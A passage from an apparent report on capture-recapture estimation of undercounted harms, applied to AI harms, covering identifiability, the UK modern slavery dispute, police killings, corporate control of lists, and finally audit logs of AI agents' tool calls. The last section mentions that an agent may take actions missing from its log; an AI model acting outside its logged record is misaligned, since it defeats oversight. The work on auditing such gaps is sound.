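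In practice, cases with a tiny chance of being recorded are almost as hard to count as cases with none. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) therefore proposes estimating only the observable population, meaning the cases whose chance of being recorded at least once is above a chosen threshold. In the opening example, that chance is 75% for a conspicuous harm and just under 10% for an obscure one. The number to estimate is therefore 1,000 with a threshold of 5% and 500 with a threshold of 10%. An outsider who used the 10% threshold would have to describe the result as the number of fairly visible harms, because it would leave out half of the people harmed.

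## Why models that fit equally well give different totals

The three lists of robot injuries contain 207 distinct injuries. Getting from there to the total takes only one more number, the share of all injuries that are on none of the lists. If that share is p₀,

N = (listed cases) / (1 − p₀)

A p₀ of 50% would mean 414 injuries in total, and a p₀ of 80% would mean 1,035. The lists show how the 207 known injuries are divided among them. For example, 10 are on all three lists and 60 are only on the journalists' list. The lists would look the same whether another 207 injuries went unrecorded or another 828.

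Longer lists would not solve this. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) splits the probability of the data into two factors. The first describes how the listed cases divide among the lists and doesn't involve the total. The second describes how many cases appear on at least one list. It has two unknowns, the total (N) and the probability that a case is missed by every list (p₀), but only one observed number. With 100 listed cases, a total of 200 and a p₀ of 50% fit about as well as a total of 1,000 and a p₀ of 90%. The best fit is a total of 100 with no cases missing, which is not a useful estimate.

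### Two populations that produce the same lists

When some individuals are more likely to be captured than others, reasonable models can predict essentially identical data from populations of very different sizes, as Link (2003) showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*.

Here is an example with two invented groups of people harmed by an AI system, which follows a recipe from Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues. Three lists record people independently, and each person has the same chance of being on each list. In the first population, that chance is 40% for 6,000 people and 80% for 1,000. In the second, it is 20% for 4,000 people and 60% for another 4,000. The average counts are:

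| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| On all three lists | 896 | 896 |
| On a given pair of lists only | 704 | 704 |
| On a given list only | 896 | 896 |
| On no list | 1,304 | 2,304 |
| Total | 7,000 | 8,000 |

A log-linear model with all three pair terms also reproduces these counts exactly, and its total is 7,543. That is too high for the first population and too low for the second. Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that this kind of unequal capture can make such an estimate too high or too low when there are three or more lists. With two lists, it can only make the estimate too low. Any two of the lists here give an estimate of 6,400.

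The gap can be much wider. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) compares two smooth distributions of capture chances for animals that a biologist tries to catch five times. The predicted shares of animals caught once, twice and so on differ by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Yet for every 100 animals caught at least once, one distribution implies 83 that were never caught and the other implies 156. The totals can also differ when no animal is nearly impossible to catch. In another of the paper's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, yet two distributions that predict identical data imply 22 and 15 unseen animals per 100 caught.

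In *On identifiability in capture-recapture models*, Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini replied that the data do determine the total within commonly used families of distributions. This helps an analyst who has a reason to believe in one family. But Link's two smooth distributions come from different families, and an outsider is unlikely to know anything about deaths linked to chatbots that would favour one over the other. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that if the analyst leaves the distribution open, the estimate of the unseen share settles on a lower bound.

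The same difficulty affects latent-class models, which divide cases into hidden groups. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that such a model determines the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups. A fourth list would distinguish the two populations in the table. The seven lists from Peru support only three groups, and the Dirichlet process mixture used for Peru allows more than three, so its total can depend on the prior no matter how many cases the lists contain.

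### Choosing an assumption and varying it

An identifying assumption is a rule for calculating p₀ from the proportions among listed cases. Most models combine such a rule with other assumptions that can be checked against the data. In the robot example, the data can show whether lists A and C need a dependence term, but not whether θ for A and B is the same inside and outside the hospital's list. Measures of fit such as AIC reflect only the testable assumptions, so two models can fit identically and give totals arbitrarily far apart.

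Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the identifying assumption first, from knowledge of how people compiled the lists. For the four lists of killings in Kosovo, they judged it plausible that the lawyers' association and Human Rights Watch had recorded deaths independently, because neither had set out to include or exclude the other's witnesses and both had interviewed in similar places. Under this assumption, the estimated total is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate from those two lists, 1,528 × 685 / 108, or 9,691 deaths, with a 95% interval of 8,074 to 11,308.

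They then made the usual log-linear assumption that there is no four-way interaction. This model also fits the 15 observed counts perfectly, but its estimate is 16,941, with an interval from 5,304 to 28,579. The later name-by-name count, at most 10,230, is much closer to the first estimate. The original estimate of 10,356 also left out the four-way interaction, but it used simpler models within regions and periods.

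The four-way assumption is also hard to defend in words. With three lists, an analyst can at least ask whether two organisations' records overlap as much among a hospital's patients as among everyone else. With four lists, the assumption is about ratios of odds ratios, and it is unclear what facts about the lists would support it.

Independence between the two sets of interviews may not be exactly true either. Human Rights Watch chose where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so a death on its list may have been more likely to reach the lawyers too. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues checked how much this would matter by varying the odds ratio:

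| θ between the two lists | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,691 | 8,074 to 11,308 |
| 1.11 | 10,534 | 8,738 to 12,330 |
| 1.25 | 11,588 | 9,568 to 13,607 |
| 1.43 | 12,942 | 10,636 to 15,249 |

θ would have to be about 2 to give the four-way assumption's total of 16,941. The main advantage of presenting the result this way is that a reader who knows something about the interviews can judge whether θ was nearer 1 or 2.

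In *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, Dulce Rubio and Kennedy propose another assumption that people can argue about. In its simplest form, the assumption is that two lists are independent among cases that have the same covariates and were missed by all the other lists. For the robot injuries, this means that among injuries that never reached the hospital, the journalists and the consumer office recorded cases independently, which gives a total of 357. A log-linear model without a term for A and B gives the same total, but unlike the new assumption, it also requires independence among the hospital's own injuries, where θ was about 2.2.

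The assumption becomes more plausible as analysts measure more covariates or find more lists, because it then has to cover fewer cases. But θ was 2.2 among the hospital's injuries, so analysts need a reason to expect it to be 1 among the rest. Dulce Rubio and Kennedy therefore also calculate a range. If θ is between 0.5 and 2 outside the hospital, there were between 282 and 507 injuries, before allowing for chance.

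### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

In 2014, the British government published an estimate that there had been 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in the UK in 2013. Modern slavery includes forced labour, sexual exploitation and similar abuses. The statistician Bernard Silverman based the estimate on six lists containing 2,744 people in total. The lists came from local authorities, charities and other non-governmental organisations, police forces, the National Crime Agency, other government bodies and the general public. When Silverman combined the police and National Crime Agency lists, only 221 people were on more than one list.

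Silverman's method started by assuming that the lists were independent. It then added terms for dependence between pairs of lists, one at a time, as long as each term improved the fit and was statistically significant. It left out all three-way interactions. The resulting estimate became part of the government's strategy for the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

Silverman (2019), in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, later tested how stable the result was. Five lists allow 1,024 models with different sets of pair terms. Most of them gave totals near the published one, but a second cluster gave much larger totals. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra terms more heavily than AIC, chose a model from that second cluster. Other methods were also unstable:

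| Method | Five lists | Without the public's list |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pair terms one at a time | 11,300 (9,900 to 13,100) | 11,000 (9,600 to 12,800) |
| Averaging decomposable graph models | 23,000 (10,400 to 33,300) | 11,400 (9,500 to 13,500) |
| Latent classes | 22,000 (15,100 to 35,200) | 12,000 (10,100 to 14,500) |
| Silverman's revised method | 13,200 (11,700 to 15,100) | 11,800 (10,400 to 13,700) |

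The public's reports often lacked the detail needed to match them to other records. Only 20 of the 336 people on the list of public reports were also on another list, compared with 40 of the 94 on the local authorities' list. Missed matches could explain at least some of the larger totals.

Silverman's revised method starts with a prior that every pair term is probably close to zero. It fits all the terms, drops those within about two standard deviations of zero, and refits the rest. Silverman considers the larger totals almost certainly spurious and prefers this method partly because it avoids them.

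Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, made two main objections to the published estimate. The first was that its interval was too narrow, because the calculation did not account for using the same data to choose the model. The five-list version they studied gave 11,313 potential victims, with an interval of 9,889 to 13,063. Including all ten pair terms hardly changed the estimate but gave a wider interval, 6,155 to 20,761.

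They then simulated 10,000 datasets in which 8,432 victims were on no list. Silverman's original procedure estimated 12,193 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. Including all the pair terms raised this to 94.4%.

Their second objection was that nobody had given a reason to leave out three-way interactions. When they started with all of these and removed the least useful terms, two remained and the estimate fell to 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485, which doesn't overlap with the published one. This model has the lower AIC and Silverman's has the lower BIC, so the choice of criterion alone can halve the total.

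*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) defended the method. Among other objections, it argued that the simulation should have used a population in which the pair terms that Silverman's procedure dropped were truly absent. *Whitehead et al. Response to "Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation"* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) answered that a sound method should work whatever the truth is. That reply is fair, because nobody knows in advance which terms are absent.

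Chan, Silverman and Vincent partly addressed the first objection by developing intervals that allow for model selection, which they did by repeating the whole procedure on resampled data (bootstrapping). Their paper, *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019), also deals with lists that have no cases in common. Silverman later reported a bootstrapped interval of 9,300 to 14,300 for the UK. According to Whitehead and colleagues, such intervals contained the true number 90% of the time in the one simulation that tested them, compared with 61.4% for unadjusted intervals.

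The second objection is harder to answer because Silverman's revised method also sets three-way interactions to zero in advance, so evidence could not change that part of the result. In March 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 method, partly because of problems with the statistical model.

### Testing the methods on known totals

Binette and Steorts found a way to test these methods without knowing the number of hidden victims. The British local authorities had listed 94 people, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers used only the overlaps among those 40 to estimate how many people the authorities had listed, and compared the answer with 94. They repeated this for other lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia, which gave 11 tests. They left one with no overlap out of their averages:

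| Method | 95% intervals that contained the true number | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pair terms, bootstrapped interval | 90% | 14% too low |
| No dependence terms | 88% | 24% too low |
| Averaging decomposable graph models | 80% | 20% too low |
| Latent classes | 60% | 39% too low |

Binette and Steorts call these results highly encouraging. The results are better than one would expect from the dispute, but the test was easy. Everybody in it was on at least one list, so it provides little evidence about victims whom no organisation could find. The subsets were also small, and the model that ignored dependence did about as well as the others.

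The same researchers found that small changes to the method or the data could greatly change the UK result. Requiring slightly stronger evidence before adding a pair term widened the interval from 10,000–15,000 to 10,000–30,000. They also recalculated the estimate as they added people to the data in random order, and found that a few people more or fewer could produce a similar jump. They concluded that the narrow interval was probably a fluke.

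### Lists with no cases in common

No one on the British local authorities' list was also on the public's list. A log-linear model with a term for that pair fits best when θ is zero, which means nobody could be on both. Combinations that include both lists then give the model no information. The six British lists have 63 observable combinations, but only 39 are useful because two pairs of lists have no overlap.

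The lack of overlap may be due to chance. If there were 12,000 victims and the two lists were independent, they would share 2.6 people on average and none about 7% of the time. Silverman's original model treated this pair as independent, while a model with all the pair terms treats overlap as impossible, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

Merging two lists can sharply change estimates from such sparse data. Six Dutch lists contained 8,234 trafficking victims from 2010 to 2015. Silverman found that merging the two smallest lists raised the estimated total from 60,300 to 146,000 when pair terms were added one at a time. In a latent class model, the same merger lowered the estimate from 150,300 to 49,100. In New Orleans, 18 of the 28 pairs of lists had no one in common. The estimate was either about 1,000 victims or about 3,400 with no upper limit, depending on how much evidence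 the procedure required before adding a pair term.

Lists of AI harm are likely to be at least as sparse. Suppose a coroners' file and a complaints file each contain 12 deaths linked to chatbots and have none in common. If the files are independent, the chance of no overlap is about 2% if there were 50 deaths in total, 86% if there were 1,000 and 99% if there were 10,000. An outsider could reasonably conclude that there were more than 50 deaths, but could not set an upper limit from the lists.

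### When an estimate is better than a raw count

Whitehead and colleagues suggest using the number of known victims to compare years and places, because its limitations are easy to understand. A count of genuine cases gives a minimum without any identifying assumption. Using the count to follow a trend requires assuming that the share of cases found stays roughly constant or changes in ways the analyst can allow for. That assumption did not hold for the invented chatbot in the first section.

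The defenders are therefore right that an estimate can be more informative than a count, but only when researchers have a reason for the identifying assumption and enough overlap between the lists to use it. For Kosovo, researchers knew who had conducted the interviews and where, so they could argue about whether two lists were independent. For New Orleans, even the statisticians knew the lists only as A to H because of legal sensitivities, so they could not explain why any two particular lists should be independent.

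The UK data fall in between. They support a minimum of 2,744 potential victims, and estimates of the total range from about 5,500 to 23,000 depending on the model. The published range of 10,000 to 13,000 mostly reflected random variation within one model, and readers could not see how much the choice of model mattered.

An outsider who estimates AI harm should publish the results of every model they tried, including the totals with each list left out in turn. They should also publish the table of overlaps and explain how each list was compiled. Silverman published the British table, which allowed Whitehead and colleagues to find the model that halved the total.

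The outsider should state the assumption in plain words next to the total. For the robots, the outsider could report 207 documented injuries, and a total of 357 if the journalists and the consumer office found injuries independently of each other among those the hospital missed. The total would be 540 if their two lists overlapped as strongly among those injuries as among the hospital's patients. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against publishing any total if no such assumption is defensible. The outsider would then report only the 207, as a minimum.

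## When the company under scrutiny controls a list

The journalists and the consumer office had no stake in how many people the robots injured, but a company that runs an AI system has a stake in how much harm its system is found to cause. The company can affect an estimate of that harm because it controls what the system logs, which logged events its staff class as harm, which of those it discloses, and whether a case that outsiders found gets matched to a user's account.

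Disclosure is the easiest to work through. Suppose an AI system has caused 1,000 cases of harm. Outsiders have found 100 of them, and the company releases records of 90. If it picks the 90 at random from a log that represents all the cases, about a tenth of them, or 9, will also be on the outsiders' list. The estimate is then 100 × 90 / 9, or 1,000. Other ways of choosing the 90 give very different results:

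| How the company chose the 90 | Cases on both lists | Distinct cases known | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 9 | 181 | 1,000 | 570 to 1,770 |
| Mostly cases already public | 60 | 130 | 150 | 140 to 170 |
| Mostly cases not yet public | 3 | 187 | 3,000 | 1,010 to 7,420 |

The lists have 100 and 90 entries in every row, so readers can't tell from their lengths how the company chose what to release. The estimate of 150 is the most misleading because it has the narrowest interval. Its lists overlap heavily only because the company released what people already knew, whereas a large overlap normally means that few cases are missing. Trying different values of θ would hardly help, since even a θ of 10 would raise the total only to 330, and reaching 1,000 would take a θ of 43.5.

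A larger release can still mislead. If the company released 500 cases, including all 100 that were already public, the estimated total would be 500 even if the true total were higher. A random sample of 90 cases would be more useful.

### Ordinary caution and deliberate choices

A company can distort the estimate without meaning to. Its lawyers might agree to confirm only what newspapers have already reported, which would make the estimate too low. They might instead withhold anything involved in a lawsuit. Harms that reach court often reach the press too, so this rule would remove public cases from the release and make the estimate too high. Both rules are cautious, so an outsider needs to know which rule a company followed to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

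Gaps in the log may also have innocent causes, such as deleting old conversations to protect privacy. They don't distort the estimate if outsiders are just as likely to find the missing cases as any others. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 cases are missing from the log. If 60 of the outsiders' 100 cases are among the 600 in the log, a random release of 90 will still share about 9 with their list, and the estimate will still be 1,000. But if outsiders can't find the 400 either, all of their cases are among the 600, so the overlap rises to 15 and the estimate falls to 600.

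Classification works in a similar way. A careful company might count a harm as genuine only if a hospital, court or newspaper has confirmed it, a rule many people would find reasonable. If 500 cases pass that test, including all 100 on the outsiders' list, a random release of 90 will include about 18 of the outsiders' cases, giving an estimate of about 500.

Other choices are hard to explain as caution. A company could read the outsiders' list, which is usually public, and pick its 90 cases to produce the overlap it wants. It could also narrow its definition of harm after an embarrassing case, or delete a log because somebody complained. Outsiders may struggle to prove any of this, since each choice can leave the same records as an innocent one.

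### Control of the matching

If only the company can connect a chatbot account to a named person, it decides how large the overlap is.

The 9 true matches in the random release give an estimate of 1,000. If the company confirms only 6 of them, the estimate rises to 1,500. If it confirms all 9 and wrongly confirms 9 others, the estimate falls to 500. A company that wanted a low total would therefore confirm doubtful matches, but its lawyers would probably prefer to deny them, because a confirmed match could help somebody sue.

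The company's denials can also lower the estimate if outsiders believe them. Suppose the company says it can find no account for 50 of the outsiders' 100 cases, and the outsiders delete those 50 as false. If all 9 matches remain, the estimate falls to 50 × 90 / 9, or 500. Outsiders should delete a case only when they have evidence against it, and the lack of a matching account is weak evidence.

Outsiders could test the company's matching with cases whose answers they already know. Some users will have saved copies of their own conversations, which prove that an account exists. If the company found 12 of 20 such accounts, its recall would be 60%, and outsiders could correct for that. They could also submit a few invented cases to see whether the company confirms false matches. The test would fail if the company could tell which cases were part of it.

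### Police killings in the United States

American police forces have had similar control over records of the people they killed. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated 7,427 killings by comparing its own list with the FBI's, and both lists relied on voluntary reporting. By 2009, eight jurisdictions, including Georgia and Maryland, had yet to take part in the Bureau's programme. The FBI's list also identified a killing as one by police only if it was recorded as justifiable.

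The two lists could not be matched by name or social security number. In *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Assessment*, Banks, Couzens and colleagues (2015) matched them for the Bureau using other details. They considered a pair of records only if the police agency, year and victim's sex agreed, and then compared date, age and ethnicity. They repeated the matching 1,000 times to allow for uncertainty, and the share of killings on the Bureau's list varied by less than two percentage points.

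Despite that stability, the matching may have missed true pairs. Of the Bureau's unmatched records, 82% had no possible match in the FBI's file with the same agency, year and sex. An error in an agency's code would rule out a true match in all 1,000 repetitions, and Banks and colleagues could not say how common such errors were.

The figure of 7,427 also assumed that agencies missing from both lists had killed no one. If those agencies instead resembled the ones that reported, the total rose to 9,937. The Bureau's later summary, *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* by Banks, Couzens and Planty, presented these figures as lower and upper bounds. It also acknowledged that the lists were not independent, because some state coordinators used the same reporting channels as the FBI.

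Lum and Ball's estimate of about 10,000 killings allows for dependence between the lists but not for agencies that failed to report, so its closeness to the upper bound is a coincidence. They warned that if those agencies had concealed killings, the true number could be 30% higher than their estimate, or about 13,000.

Later researchers had a list that the police did not compile, *The Guardian*'s news-based record of deaths in 2015. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, the newspaper had 1,086 deaths that fitted the study's definition, and death certificates identified 523. The two sources shared 487, which gave an estimated total of 1,166, with a 95% interval of 1,153 to 1,184. The yearly averages compare as follows:

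| Lists and assumptions | Period | Killings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two official lists, independent | 2003–2009 and 2011 | 928 |
| Two official lists, adjusted for missing agencies | 2003–2009 and 2011 | 1,242 |
| Two official lists, adjusted for dependence | 2003–2009 and 2011 | 1,250 |
| News list and death certificates, independent | 2015 | 1,166 |

This is only a rough check because the years and definitions differ, but it suggests that 928 was too low and that Lum and Ball were right about the direction of the error. In *Correction*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) amended their own comparison to say that Lum and Ball's yearly figure was higher than theirs.

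The 2015 estimate also assumed independence, but it could be off by much less because the newspaper had found an estimated 93% of the deaths. Under that assumption, only 44 deaths were missing from both lists. A θ of 5 would raise that number to 221 and the total by 15%, to 1,343. Dependence matters far less when outsiders have a nearly complete list. They could compile one for police killings because the press reports almost all of them, but it covers most kinds of harm from AI less completely.

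### When agencies confirm or deny cases

The Bureau then tried asking agencies about cases that outsiders had found. *Arrest-Related Deaths Program Redesign Study, 2015–16*, by Banks, Ruddle and colleagues, describes how the Bureau searched the news for arrest-related deaths of all kinds and found 379 from June to August 2015. It asked the police agencies and the coroners or medical examiners involved to confirm or deny each one.

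At least one of the two offices denied 60 of the deaths. The most common reason, in 24 cases, was that the agency had no record of the person. In about 15 cases, including suicides and accidents during police pursuits, the agency said the death was outside the programme's scope, but public information showed it was not. In two cases, both offices said the person was still alive, and the Bureau removed those. It found no reason to exclude the other 58. If it had deleted every death that either office denied, it would have lost 15% of its list by mistake.

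The agencies also reported 48 deaths that the search had missed, and the Bureau could find no news coverage of 34 of them. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *BJS Releases Arrest-Related Deaths Program* reports that press searches alone find most killings by police, while asking agencies helps to find accidents, suicides and natural deaths. Similarly, a company's records would probably be most useful for finding harms that the news didn't cover.

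The agencies' 48 deaths and the remaining 377 made a total of 425, and the Bureau projected about 1,900 arrest-related deaths over a year. If 64% of those were homicides, as in the three months it studied, there would be about 1,200 homicides, close to the estimate for 2015. The Bureau could check denials against newspapers and a second office, but there may be no other source to check when a chatbot company says that a dead person had no account.

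*Strategic Bureaucratic Opacity* (2023) compared neighbouring US counties and found 46% more unreported police killings where law enforcement could certify the cause of death. Officials most often reclassified these deaths as homicides in undetermined circumstances. In the 2015 data, death certificates were much more likely to omit the police's role when the person had not been shot. The cause of such a death is easier to dispute, as is the cause of a suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

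### Employers' injury records

Employers' injury records are a closer parallel, since the employer runs the workplace and also writes the log. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys these logs every year, and injured workers can claim compensation. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, compared the survey data with compensation claims in six states for 1998 to 2001. They included only injuries that kept people off work for longer than the state's waiting period for compensation, usually three days, because both sources should have recorded these.

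The records had enough detail to match well. Between 90% and 95% of the links came from pairs that agreed on eight items, including the employer, the worker's surname and the date of injury. Two reviewers chose the rest from a ranked list of possible matches. If the survey and the compensation systems captured injuries independently, the survey missed almost 340,000 injuries, the compensation systems missed over 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither.

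Independence is implausible because employers influence both lists. The same person may fill in the survey and file the compensation claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will rarely appear on either list. Boden and Ozonoff also cite earlier research which found that employers reported 10% fewer injuries to the survey because of laws that made compensation harder to claim. Those laws did not change what employers had to report, so the drop is good evidence that one list affects the other.

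With no third list, Boden and Ozonoff tried different values of θ. The table gives the estimated share of injuries on at least one list in three of the states:

| θ | Washington | Oregon | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 90% | 76% | 67% |
| 5 | 86% | 68% | 57% |

Surveys of workers come closest to a fuller count, and they suggest that the records miss more injuries than we would estimate by assuming the records are independent. In Oregon, one survey found that compensation claims covered 61% of injuries in 2002. Boden and Ozonoff estimated 77% with a θ of 1 and 61% with a θ of 5. In Washington, a survey found that 52% of injured workers had filed a claim, far below even the 84% estimated with a θ of 5. But these surveys included minor injuries, which workers are less likely to claim for, so they don't establish the true θ.

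Many gaps in employers' logs have mundane explanations. In Minnesota, employers left out disputed claims, did not update entries, or decided that an injury was unrelated to work. Some may also have feared that a high injury rate would bring an inspection. An AI company's log could have similar gaps if busy staff decide whether the system caused the harm described in each complaint. A complaint form inside the product would not provide an independent second list, because the same staff might handle both lists.

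Harms to people in a weak position may be especially likely to go uncounted. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared two registers and estimated that 22.6% of injuries to workers in insecure jobs were in neither, compared with 15% of injuries to other workers.

Deaths at work are easier to count. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* found no clear difference between two-list estimates of these deaths in Norway and the number in four registers combined. Official lists that share some sources can therefore still give a sound estimate, at least for an event as hard to overlook as a death, although the four registers could have missed some of the same deaths.

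### Vaccine reports and hospital cases

Vaccine safety is a better model for AI because researchers could look for cases themselves. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System relies on voluntary reports. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) compared those reports with cases from two separate studies of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in infants who had received a rotavirus vaccine.

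The comparison covered 19 states from December 1998 to June 1999. The researchers matched cases by birth date, sex, state, and the dates of vaccination and diagnosis. They found 84 cases, of which 35 matched, and estimated that the reporting system had received 47% of all cases. These figures imply a total of about 95 cases.

The matched data also showed increases in risk similar to those in the two studies. An infant was about 23 times as likely as usual to develop the condition three to seven days after vaccination. This agreement is only a weak check, because the two studies had supplied many of the cases. The matched data are not a later, fuller count like the one for police killings.

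The researchers did not need a manufacturer to tell them which cases matched, because both lists had the same details about each infant. In a study of chatbot harm, a hospital could record that a patient had used a chatbot, but its records would not normally identify the account. It would therefore be easier for outsiders to copy the researchers' method of finding cases than their method of matching them.

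### What the law makes AI companies report

If companies had to report harms and regulators published the reports, outsiders would not have to rely on voluntary releases. Capture-recapture needs records of individual cases that are detailed enough to match to another list, or at least a count of the cases two lists share. A percentage like the one OpenAI published for conversations about suicide can't be matched to another list because it doesn't identify individual cases.

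Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the main reporting duties as of May 2026, and none of them gives the public such records:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
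| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | The state |

The European law has the widest scope, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. The reports also go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. Even if California and New York published every report, their laws would help little in estimating everyday harm, because one person's suicide or a wrongly rejected job application is not a catastrophe as these laws define it.

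California allows 15 days for a report and New York will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Audits could reveal whether a company keeps honest records, but the Illinois law probably won't give outsiders a public list of cases.

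Regulators could make such reports far more useful by recording which cases reached them more than once. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives the example of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which American pilots, airports and others report through several channels. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the government's database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. A regulator that deletes duplicates without recording them can no longer use the overlap to estimate how many collisions nobody reported.

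### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about significant risks, including risks from AI. *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, tested whether these disclosures cover the harms in public databases. It collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after. Language models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types, and the paper checked whether the types matched.

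For half of the incidents, the company disclosed no risk of that type either before the incident or in its next filing. This share was 33% for system failures, such as security flaws and false answers, and 98% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The overall share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so companies now warn investors about many more types of harm.

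A warning about a type of risk does not record individual cases. If a company says that its chatbot may give inaccurate answers, an outsider cannot use that statement to identify anyone who acted on such an answer. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

Those 33 appear in both the databases and the filings, but the overlap alone is not enough for an estimate. The study started from known incidents and looked for them in the filings, so it doesn't show how many other incidents the filings contain. By the Lincoln-Petersen formula, each incident that companies had reported and the databases had missed would add about 58 to the estimated total. Dependence between the two sources would also be a serious problem, since an incident that worries investors has probably been in the news.

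These omissions aren't necessarily dishonest. Companies must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one injury may not matter to the finances of a very large company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72. Because the rule serves investors, disclosure depends on the financial cost to the company rather than the harm to the public.

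### Reasons to withhold records

Companies have good reasons not to publish their logs, the strongest of which is privacy. To match a death to a conversation, outsiders would need details such as the person's age, town and date of death, and those details could reveal to neighbours what the person had told a chatbot. Security is another reason, because a record of how somebody got a model to help with a crime could show others how to do the same.

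Lawsuits make companies cautious even when they have nothing to hide, because an early answer may turn out to be wrong and a court may treat it as an admission. The police survey had the same problem. A quarter of the agencies did not respond. Banks and colleagues had expected a low response, partly because many deaths were still under investigation or the subject of civil cases.

Regulators may also receive fewer reports if the reports are published. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that people are less willing to report their mistakes voluntarily if doing so could lead to a fine. Systems for learning from accidents therefore tend to need different rules from systems for punishing those responsible, and few systems manage to do both.

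These are better arguments against publishing the log than against letting an independent body compare it with other lists. Boden and Ozonoff worked with individual injury records under strict confidentiality rules and published only totals. The researchers who studied police killings in 2015 sent names and birth years to the National Death Index, a restricted government database, and received the recorded causes of death. A regulator could do the same with a company's log and a file of public complaints. It would need to publish just three numbers: how many cases appear only in the log, only in the complaints, and in both.

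More lists would make the company's own list less important. *Killings of social movement leaders in Colombia* (Rozo Ángel and Ball, 2019) used six sources, including a state body, the Ombudsman's Office. The sources documented 280 killings in 2018, and the estimated total was 284. With that many lists, an analyst can leave out one that seems untrustworthy and see whether the estimate changes. The researchers could still make an estimate for 2017 without one organisation's list, which was not public for that year.

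Outsiders should add a company's released cases to the documented minimum. They should not use those cases to estimate a total unless they know how the company chose them, or have an independent comparison or several other lists. In the example at the start of this section, they would report between 130 and 187 known cases, depending on the release. A regulator with access to the log could improve on that count, but only for harms that left some trace in the log.

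## Counting AI agents' actions that no log recorded

A regulator who can read a company's log of its AI agents' actions still needs to know whether the log is complete. These agents are programs, usually driven by a language model, that act through tool calls, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. Each call should leave a log entry, but entries can disappear before anybody reads them.

A hash chain, the common protection against tampering, doesn't reveal the loss of a log's newest entries. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. But if a crash wipes out the newest entries, the rest still form a valid, shorter chain. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, crashed a database whose settings let it confirm entries before writing them to disk. Over five runs, the database lost 7 decisions about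 tool calls that the system had already sent out, and every chain still passed its check.

Finding an action missing from a log requires a record kept by someone else. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a firm whose signed log contains three emails that its agent sent to outsiders, while the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The fourth could be an unlogged action by the agent or an email sent by a person using the account. Zhao also proves that nobody can confirm from a company's own records alone that every action complied with a policy, because the records would look the same if the company had left out a violation.

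Preventing the losses is better than estimating them later. The system that Shaw tested normally saves each decision before sending it out, and it lost none in 70 runs with crashes and other injected faults. Saving first slows the system, and one customer could get only about 58 decisions a second on the test laptop. If a system doesn't save decisions first, an auditor has to estimate what is missing.

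### An experiment with a known total

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested whether capture-recapture can estimate how many actions are missing from the logs. A ledger withheld from the estimator recorded every action, so the estimate could be checked against the true number. In Kosovo and Gaza, researchers could compare an estimate only with a later count or survey that was itself incomplete.

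The experiment used 216 recorded sessions of agents from two model families. Each run replayed 24 of them on a laptop over about two minutes, with between 316 and 353 actions in total. Two separate programs made the calls and shared no numbering that would have exposed a gap. Three incomplete records were available to the estimator:

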